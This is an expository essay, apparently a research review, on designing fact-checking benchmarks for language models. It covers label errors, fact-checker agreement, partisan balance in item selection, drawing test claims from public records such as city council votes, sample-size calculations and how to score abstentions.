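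The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error on the new claims but put only 62.2% of them in the right category, compared with 81.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Squared error rewards a model for giving cautious scores near 0 when it is unsure, while accuracy doesn't.

Claude's error fell from 0.453 to 0.183 when it could search for pages older than the claim. If the pages' dates are right, earlier pages often contain enough evidence to judge a new claim before anyone has fact-checked it. Even with search, Claude's error was equivalent to reversing about one verdict in 22.

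Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that only the newest quarter is generally suitable for reliable testing. The other 24,000 claims are still useful for before-and-after comparisons, but a high score on them has the usual ambiguity.

### What balancing and filtering cost

Only about 0.3% of the ClaimReview records yielded a sound claim. To make sound claims half of the benchmark, the team had GPT-5.2 and Gemini rewrite unsound claims using the facts in the fact-checks. The paper reports 147 original sound claims, so models wrote about 99% of the roughly 12,450 sound claims in the benchmark. A model's acceptance rate on true claims therefore depends almost entirely on sentences written by models rather than by politicians or social-media users.

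The corrected claims might also have a recognisable style. The team excluded 23% of them because they didn't resemble something people would share, then tested whether two models classified corrected claims more accurately than original sound ones. Neither model did. GPT-5.2 correctly classified 71.4% of the original sound claims and 66.3% of a sample of corrected ones, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly classified 88.4% and 83.7%. A model trained on many corrected claims could still learn to recognise their style.

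Not all fact-checkers have a shortage of true claims. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found that Snopes rated a claim true or mostly true in 28.65% of its articles, and PolitiFact in 10.95%. The much lower share in VeriTaS probably results partly from its stricter scoring and from stage 4, which discarded more than half of the records it processed because the programs couldn't retrieve an original post. The process favours viral posts over remarks in a speech or debate. The team also prioritised claims with images or videos, up to 80% of the set, which makes VeriTaS less suitable for testing knowledge of ordinary political statements.

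Another drawback is that VeriTaS leaves out claims on which the four scoring models strongly disagreed. This filter removed only 318 original claims (0.9%) but about 3,100 corrected ones (9.9%). Many of these were probably ambiguous or difficult, so the remaining claims may be easier than those people encounter. In the human check, the filter hardly changed the labels' error, which was 0.034 with it and 0.035 without it. Averaging several models' scores helped more, since each of the four models alone had an error between 0.042 and 0.076.

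### How wrong labels lower a score

Even careful filtering leaves some wrong labels. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy and *e* the share of items with a label error. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model is no more likely to be wrong on items with wrong labels. The model then scores a point in two cases. Either its answer and the label are both right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*), or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)*e*. So

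measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

Imagine a model that is right on 95% of famous claims and 95% of new ones. Researchers have had years to correct the labels on the famous claims, so only 1% are wrong, compared with 12% on the new claims. The model scores

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 94.1%

on the famous claims and

0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 84.2%

on the new ones. The ten-point gap looks like memorisation, but the model is equally accurate on both sets.

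If researchers recheck a random sample of labels to estimate *e*, they can recover the true accuracy from the measured accuracy *m*:

*a* = (*m* − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*).

This correction fails if the model and the fact-checker make the same mistakes. If a fact-checker is wrong 12% of the time, a model that repeats every verdict will score 100%, while a model that is always right will score 88%.

We can use the same reasoning to ask whether bad labels caused Gemini 3.1 Pro's error in VeriTaS to rise from about 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose every mistake is a complete reversal with an error of 4. The rise then means that reversals went from 7.5% of claims to 17.5%. If all the older labels were right, the share of wrong labels among the newer claims would have to satisfy

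0.075(1 − *e*) + 0.925*e* = 0.175,

which gives *e* = 0.118, or about 12%. The human check found mismatches on only 2.5% of claims, so errors in converting verdicts are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Wrong verdicts by the fact-checkers would have to explain most of it.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Researchers rarely have a better source against which to check fact-checkers, so they usually compare fact-checkers with one another. An early comparison by the political scientist Chloe Lim was discouraging. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker both examined only about one statement in ten. On those statements, their ratings had a Cohen's κ of 0.52. This statistic is

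κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two outlets would agree 30% of the time by chance, a κ of 0.52 means they actually agreed about 66% of the time. Poynter (2017) called the preliminary study's conclusions imperfect, though it also described assigning a rating as an editorial method rather than a scientific one. In the published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) reports that the two outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on ratings such as "Half True" and "Mostly False".

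Lee and colleagues used a program to find matching claims in 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles from 2016 to August 2022. They found 749 matches, of which 521 (69.6%) had the same rating. They then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes had extra ratings, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
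| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One outlet checked the claim earlier | 13 |
| The outlets contradicted each other | 1 |

The contradiction concerned a remark by Ben Carson about voter fraud. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American.

Finding only one contradiction in 749 pairs is reassuring, but people had to examine every difference to reach that figure. After Lee and colleagues merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", 193 pairs (25.8%) still differed. A program that builds a test automatically would have to handle these differences. The matches also cover only 6.4% of Snopes's articles, and claims that two outlets chose to check are probably better known than the rest. We can't assume that outlets would agree as often on obscure claims that only one of them has checked.

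In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast in verdicts on Donald Trump's statements. PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was false. The study concerned false and misleading statements, which makes agreement on the basic verdict easier. These studies support using broad true/false labels and leaving out the middle ratings. But this excludes many political statements that are partly true, so a model's score won't measure how it handles them.

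### The dispute over fact-checkers' methods

Agreement is useful only if fact-checkers' methods are sound. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) objects that fact-checkers give a single verdict to statements containing several facts and rate predictions about events that haven't happened. It argues that these practices assume facts are never open to interpretation. For example, "The tax cut created two million jobs and will pay for itself" contains a figure, a causal claim and a prediction, and a single rating doesn't distinguish between them.

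Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from outlets that don't fact-check regularly or consistently, so their selection of cases was open to the same objection they had made against fact-checkers. She also treated agreement between fact-checkers as evidence of accuracy. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as easily.

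Uscinski is right that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, especially if fact-checkers rely on one another's work. But shared bias is a much weaker explanation for agreement when anyone can look up the answer, such as how a senator voted. His objection is stronger for disputed causes and predictions. A test maker can avoid much of the problem by choosing claims that contain one fact about the past and splitting statements that contain several.

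Fact-checkers are also still debating how serious an error must be to make a claim false. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes judging a claim by whether it leaves people with a substantively false understanding. Under that test, naming the wrong type of plane might not matter, but naming the wrong winner of an election would. A literal fact-checker could still call the claim about the plane false, so a benchmark that combined both approaches would label similar mistakes differently.

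### LiveFact and evidence that is still arriving

Sometimes the right answer changes because new evidence appears. In *LiveFact* (2026), Xu, Jin and colleagues describe a monthly benchmark for such cases. For the first edition, they collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them, divided almost equally into real, fake and ambiguous. Each model judged every claim three times, using evidence up to three days before the event's headline date, up to that date, and up to three days after it.

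LiveFact scores the answers in two ways. The first always uses the final label. The second uses the label a person could justify from the evidence available, so a true claim can have the correct answer "ambiguous" at first and "real" later. These are the labels in the second method:

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
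| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

With the earliest evidence, GPT-5.2 matched the final label on 47.6% of claims and the evidence-based label on 80.7%. Llama 3.3 70B matched the evidence-based label on only 23.7% because it often gave firm verdicts without enough evidence. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would match the evidence-based label on 84.2% of claims, more than any of the 18 models in the main comparison. But its macro-F1 would be 0.30, compared with 0.64 for GPT-5.2, which could identify some of the claims that the early evidence settled.

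GPT-5.2's mistakes were mostly cautious. Of the 1,390 claims that the evidence showed to be fake by the headline date, it labeled only three real and 147 ambiguous, and it gave no answer on 83. A test that counts only correct answers would score all 233 the same.

LiveFact may label a claim fake when the evidence it provides leaves the claim ambiguous. One of its fake claims, made up by o4-mini, is that a leaked bulletin showed three Chinese astronauts, stranded in orbit, had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. The claim is almost certainly false, but news about the mission might neither confirm nor contradict it, and "ambiguous" would then be a reasonable answer. The evidence consists only of page titles, outlet names and dates, so a model may lack details that the full articles contain. Researchers reviewed every claim at least three times, but they were all authors of the paper, and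 outside reviewers might have drawn the line between fake and ambiguous differently.

Xu and colleagues tested for memorisation by replacing names with invented ones. The accuracy of a version of Qwen3-30B deliberately trained on the test answers fell from 99.9% to 84.8% with the latest evidence, while the ordinary version's fell from 77.0% to 71.4%. They report that renaming changed only 1.5% of the ordinary version's answers, which can't be right if its accuracy fell by more than five points. The deliberate contamination is still obvious, but their combined measure, which multiplies the fall by the share of changed answers, exaggerates the difference between the two versions.

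Three more days of evidence may be enough to confirm a resignation or a vote count, but would not have been enough to judge the claim that Covid-19 was man-made. PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on that claim after eight months.

### Invented claims, delayed labels and primary records

Inventing claims is the fastest way to get new items with known labels. Generating LiveFact's claims with o4-mini cost about $56. If a researcher writes both a fictional budget and a claim about it, the label is certain, and no fact-checker can have already published the claim. However, a model may handle invented documents well but know little about actual budgets. Labels are less reliable for invented claims about real events because the evidence may not refute a made-up claim, as the oxygen example shows.

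Delayed labelling would still use real claims. Researchers would collect rumours on the day they appear, record each model's answers immediately, and wait perhaps six months before deciding which answers were right. A fact-check published during those months could improve the label without affecting the stored answers. Lee and colleagues give an example of why waiting helps. In April 2021, Snopes rated as "Unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack, and PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later.

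Because of the delay, companies may have replaced the models by the time the labels are ready, and researchers can't test a newer search-enabled model as fairly unless they can reliably block pages published later. Fact-checkers will also ignore many of the claims. If they examine only the 150 most widely shared of 500 rumours, the test will again over-represent well-covered claims. Researchers would have to pay people to investigate the other 350 or a random sample of them. They can't count on existing organisations to do this. Ryan reports that three-quarters of more than 100 fact-checkers in a survey described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis.

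Primary records avoid much of the delay, because a parliament's voting record or a court judgment can provide a reliable label even if no journalist has written about the claim. Judging a claim from a remembered record still counts as verification, so records are especially useful for closed-book tests. They work less well for viral rumours about secret meetings or altered videos, which often leave no official record.

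Official figures can also change. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that its count of jobs in March of that year was 911,000 too high. A claim that matched the original count would have been labeled "true" before this revision and perhaps "false" after it. The test item should therefore name the release it refers to, and the researcher should save a copy of that release with the label.

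## Choosing obscure political items that can still be checked

Researchers can use council minutes and voting records to label claims that no journalist has checked, but they still have to choose which of the millions of recorded facts to turn into test items. People who study human belief in misinformation have dealt with this problem for longer, and their choice of items has changed the answer to the much-debated question of whether American conservatives believe more falsehoods than liberals.

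### How item choice changed the results for people

Earlier surveys often asked about climate change, Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction and Barack Obama's birthplace. Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Conservatives’ susceptibility to political misperceptions*, pointed out that prominent Republicans had made misleading statements about all three, so conservatives might do better on a wider range of subjects. Every two weeks in the first half of 2019, they chose ten true and ten false stories from those with the most social media engagement. They summarised each story in a short statement and asked a panel of Americans whether the statement was true.

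Conservatives still distinguished truths from falsehoods less well than liberals did, but the statements were politically lopsided. Of the 120 true statements, 65.0% helped the left and 10.0% helped the right. Of the 120 false ones, 23.3% helped the left and 45.8% helped the right.

That mix can produce a gap without any difference in knowledge. Imagine people who know nothing about the news and believe 80% of claims that help their side, 40% of claims that help the other side and 60% of the rest. On Garrett and Bond's statements, they would get these results:

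| Group | True claims believed | False claims believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 71.0% | 55.5% | +15.5 points |
| Conservatives | 49.0% | 64.5% | −15.5 points |

The liberals and conservatives are equally biased and uninformed, but the liberals look well informed and the conservatives look worse than ignorant. A language model with no relevant knowledge but a tendency to accept claims that help Democrats would get the same score as the liberals.

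In the real data, conservatives still did somewhat worse after Garrett and Bond adjusted for the mix, so it explained only part of the gap. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, found that item choice mattered more. He reanalyzed a widely cited experiment by Pennycook and Rand, in which Clinton supporters had been better than Trump supporters at telling 12 true headlines from 12 false ones. He drew 500 random sets of 16 from the same 24 headlines, keeping the balance of true and false and of pro-Democratic and pro-Republican items. Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2% of the sets, so the same participants' answers would have led to a different conclusion in the rest.

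This probably understates the problem, because any two of those sets share at least eight headlines. If the original headlines were a random sample from a large pool, results from completely new sets of 24 would vary about 1.4 times as much.

Clemm von Hohenberg then drew his own items at random, 40 from about 775,000 Google News articles and 40 from 710 items that fact-checkers had rated. On a scale from 0 to 6, extreme liberals rated true items 1.13 points more accurate than false ones, and extreme conservatives rated them 0.6 points more accurate. But the false items leaned more conservative than the true ones. When he selected more politically balanced subsets, the difference between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear, as did another finding that liberals were more swayed than conservatives by whether an item suited their politics.

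These rebalanced subsets came from only 80 items, a third as many as Garrett and Bond had, so the evidence that balance shrinks the gap is stronger than the evidence that balance removes it. Either way, a researcher who picks items by hand can influence the result without meaning to. Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) warn of this in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*. They recommend testing items on a separate group of people before the study, as they did with 224 headlines.

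Researchers sometimes choose a lopsided set of items deliberately. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* describes an experiment on whether incentives reduce partisan bias. The researchers chose 16 headlines on which Democrats and Republicans had already disagreed sharply. Such a set is useful for measuring a change in the partisan gap, but the size of the gap in it reveals little about headlines in general. Similarly, a test made of claims that an earlier chatbot got wrong can't show how often chatbots are wrong.

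### Drawing candidates from public records

The researcher should therefore define the full set of facts the test is meant to represent and draw from it at random. For local politics, this set might be every roll-call vote in 2020 by an American city council that publishes its minutes. Some draws will be unusable. Clemm von Hohenberg replaced these with further random draws until he had 40 usable items from each source, which is much safer than looking for a good substitute.

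Several kinds of record settle facts that few people ever write about:

| Source | Facts it settles | Facts it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | The figure in a named release | Whether a policy caused the change |
| Roll-call votes | How each member voted on a motion | Why they voted that way |
| Court dockets | Whether someone sued, and how the case ended | Whether an allegation in the lawsuit is true |
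| Council minutes | What the council decided | Usually, what members said in the debate |
| Corrections in local papers | What the paper got wrong, and the right version | Whether other outlets made the same mistake |

Corrections are especially useful because they supply a false claim that somebody published. With the other sources, test writers usually have to invent one by changing a detail.

Parties' own statements can also serve as records. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) describes a German test in which models receive a political proposition, a party and an election year, and must predict the party's position. The ground truth is the party's official response, so answers can be checked without judging whether the policy is good. However, a model can often guess the position from the party's general outlook without knowing the response.

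One example is a city council vote in Santa Barbara, California. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), a study of council meetings, cites the official minutes for 10 March 2020, which record a four-to-three roll-call vote on the Alameda Padre Serra appeal, named after a local street. The test item could be "Santa Barbara City Council's roll-call vote on the Alameda Padre Serra appeal on 10 March 2020 was four to three."

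The false version should be about as plausible as the true one. "The vote was unanimous" would be a poor choice, because councils often vote unanimously and a model that knew nothing about this vote might accept the claim for that reason. "Five to two" is better, and it has the same tone as the true version, so the wording doesn't hint at which is true. Each model should see only one version, chosen at random.

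### Asking partisans which side a claim helps

The next step is to code which party each statement favours, and the researcher's own opinion is not enough. Garrett and Bond had five Democrats and five Republicans rate how each statement, if true, would make them feel about each party's candidates or causes, on an 11-point scale from worse to better. A statement counted as favouring whichever party it helped more or hurt less, or neither party if the two groups of raters contradicted each other.

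Clemm von Hohenberg began his question with "Assume the above information is entirely accurate" and asked whether the information was more favourable to liberals, to conservatives or to neither. This assumption matters because knowing that a claim is false can change a rater's answer. A false accusation against a Democratic senator would hurt Democrats if it were true, but a rater who knows it is false may say that it helps them because it embarrasses the accusers. Raters should therefore not learn the verdict until they have finished.

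Asking raters which party a statement helps is more reliable than counting the names in it. For example, the data of Chuai and colleagues include a statement that Tony Evers, the Democratic governor of Wisconsin, had distributed only a third of the state's Covid relief money. They classed it as Democratic because it names a Democrat, which suits a study of who gets mentioned, but most raters would presumably say that it helps Republicans.

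Ten raters per claim may be too few for borderline cases. Clemm von Hohenberg had 385 people rate ten items each, which gave about 48 ratings per item. If individual ratings on his five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 48 has a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.32 for an average of ten. More raters would not be very expensive. Garrett and Bond paid $0.15 per rating, so ten ratings for each of 400 claims would cost $600 before any platform fees.

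City offices in California are officially non-partisan, and the Santa Barbara item names nobody, so raters would probably say that it helps neither side. If they do, it belongs in a separate neutral group, where it can help show how coverage affects accuracy when party plays no part. Adding a party label to fit it into another group would change the claim.

### Scoring coverage and filling every combination

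The researcher then counts each claim's rebuttals and confirmations in fact-check archives and open training corpora, and sets the cut-offs for "low" and "high" counts before testing any model. "Low" might mean at most one published verdict and "high" at least twenty, with claims in between left out. The researcher doesn't count the minutes of the Santa Barbara meeting, because they record the fact without giving a verdict on a claim.

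A claim that fewer people have heard can still be believed by about as many. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* reports a 2012 survey on eight false claims, four against each presidential candidate, chosen partly because they had received different amounts of media coverage. In the survey, 90.8% of respondents had heard the claim that Obama was a Muslim, and 29.0% endorsed it. Only 58.0% had heard the claim that he was a socialist who wanted government to own the means of production, but 30.8% endorsed it. Neither figure measures how often anyone had rebutted the claim, so a claim's popularity is a poor measure of how much rebuttal it has received.

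A complete test needs claims for all eight combinations of valence, truth and coverage. State legislatures are convenient for the obscure ones because members have party labels. Suppose that a Republican and a Democrat in the same chamber both voted against a popular bill to pay for school meals:

| Coverage and truth | Helps Democrats if true | Helps Republicans if true |
|---|---|---|
| High, true | Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020. | The laptop in the news in October 2020 belonged to Hunter Biden. |
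| High, false | Starlink stole the 2024 election from Harris. | Voting machines stole the 2020 election from Trump. |
| Low, true | The Republican voted against the bill. | The Democrat voted against the bill. |
| Low, false | The Democrat voted for the bill. | The Republican voted for the bill. |

All four obscure claims come from one roll-call vote and have the same form and about the same difficulty. Raters should still confirm which side each claim helps, since some Republicans may be proud of a vote against new spending.

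Heavily covered claims are harder to find in equal numbers. If only one widely shared truth in ten helps the right, as in Garrett and Bond's data, a researcher who needs 50 of them will have to examine about 500 truths. Equal numbers are useful for comparing the combinations, but they don't reflect how often people encounter each one. To estimate accuracy on the claims people encounter, the researcher should weight each combination by how common it is.

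### Looking for a memorised verdict and labelling from the record

Low coverage makes a memorised verdict unlikely but doesn't rule it out. In a separate conversation, the researcher can ask the model for any information it has about the claim and about anyone who has checked it, much as the ClaimReview2025Q4 test does. If the model describes an existing fact-check, the researcher should remove the item from the low-coverage group for that model. If its answer includes the four-to-three Santa Barbara vote but no verdict, the item can stay, because using the vote count to judge the claim is verification. The researcher must not remove items just because the model answers them correctly, as this would automatically lower its score on obscure claims.

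The Santa Barbara item won't stay obscure, because *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* reports the tally. A model trained after the paper's publication in April 2026 could learn the answer there. Researchers should keep their own items private until they finish testing.

Two people then independently label every claim using the primary record, without knowing which details the researcher has changed. They can answer "true", "false" or "the record doesn't settle it", and a third person examines any disagreement. For the item about the tally, they need only the four ayes and three noes. A claim that the council rejected the appeal would take more care, because members vote on a motion. If the motion was to deny the appeal, the four ayes were votes against the appeal.

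It helps to find the record before writing the claim. The study of council meetings found no minutes for one meeting in Compton, another Californian city, so a test writer would have to drop any claim about a vote at that meeting.

A language model can help find candidates but shouldn't label them. In the same study, research assistants listed 133 issues from seven council meetings and a model listed 131, but only 102 matched. For the Santa Barbara meeting, the model listed 30 issues and the assistants 15, partly because the recording was split across several videos. Searching with a model is fairly harmless if people check each result, but a model's mistake in a label could go unnoticed, particularly if the model being tested makes the same mistake.

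### How many items the comparison needs

Suppose that a model is right on 90% of heavily covered claims and 80% of obscure ones. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of items needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

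The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.8,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196.

About 200 items per coverage level, or 400 in total, is therefore enough. Spread over the eight combinations, that is 50 each.

Smaller or more complicated differences need far more:

| Comparison | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 90% against 80% | about 200 per group |
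| 90% against 85% | about 680 per group |
| 90% against 80%, with 5% of labels wrong in both groups | about 290 per group |
| Whether the coverage gap is 10 points larger for one party's claims | about 390 in each of four groups |

Claims from the same source also provide less information than claims from separate sources, because a model trained heavily on one meeting's minutes may get every item from that meeting right. With five claims per meeting and a correlation of 0.1 between answers on the same meeting, the researcher needs 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many items, or about 275 instead of 196. The four claims from one school-meals vote have the same drawback. Taking one claim from each of many meetings is usually better.

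### Do obscure items only test trivia?

One objection to such obscure items is that people don't need a chatbot to know how Santa Barbara's council voted on one appeal in 2020. A model may fail on them because it lacks the information, not because it is untruthful, and a larger model may do better only because it has memorised more.

That is a fair criticism of a test that allows only "true" or "false" as answers. If the model can also answer "I don't know", researchers can count ignorance separately from false assertion. *LocalBench* (2025), a test of knowledge about American counties, reports both a model's accuracy and the share of questions it answers.

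The researcher then has to decide how to count these answers. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* describes a survey that asked whether removing a headline was censorship. Its analysis treated "Do not know" as missing, because counting it as "No" would have given undecided people an opinion they had not expressed. It would be just as wrong to count a model's "I don't know" as "false". Leaving those answers out would flatter a model that answers only the easiest questions. It is better to report them as a result of their own, as in this invented example:

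| Model and coverage | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, high coverage | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Model A, low coverage | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Model B, high coverage | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Model B, low coverage | 55% | 0% | 45% |

With equal numbers of both kinds of claim, Model B has higher total accuracy, at 75% to Model A's 67.5%. But on obscure claims, Model B does little better than chance and makes false assertions more than four times as often as Model A, which is right 80% of the time when it answers. Most users would be better off with Model A, but the reason is clear only when results are reported separately for each coverage level.

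Models should know how the test treats a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above

*k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 1, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and with *k* = 3, only when it is more than 75% sure. A model that has not been told the penalty may guess because most tests reward guessing.

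Obscure items can also reveal political bias unrelated to knowledge. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, distinguish a person's ability to tell true from false, their general readiness to accept claims, and their greater readiness to accept claims that suit their views. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that people without time pressure were more ready to call a headline true if it suited their politics, but that this political fit made no clear difference to how well they told true headlines from false ones.

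The same two quantities can be calculated for a model. Let *H* be the share of true claims it accepts and *F* the share of false ones, and let *z* convert each share into a position on the normal curve (0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80%). Then

ability to tell them apart = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

reluctance to accept claims = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2.

Suppose a model accepts 80% of true and 30% of false obscure claims that help Democrats, but 60% of true and 13% of false ones that help Republicans. Its ability to tell true claims from false ones is about 1.4 for both groups, but its reluctance to accept claims is −0.16 for those that help Democrats and 0.44 for those that help Republicans. The model therefore applies a stricter standard to claims that help Republicans.

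Asking each obscure question again with the record supplied, as in the invented Serbian example, tests a model's judgement while requiring almost no recall of trivia. If a model still gets the Santa Barbara tally wrong when given the minutes, the vote's obscurity did not cause the error.
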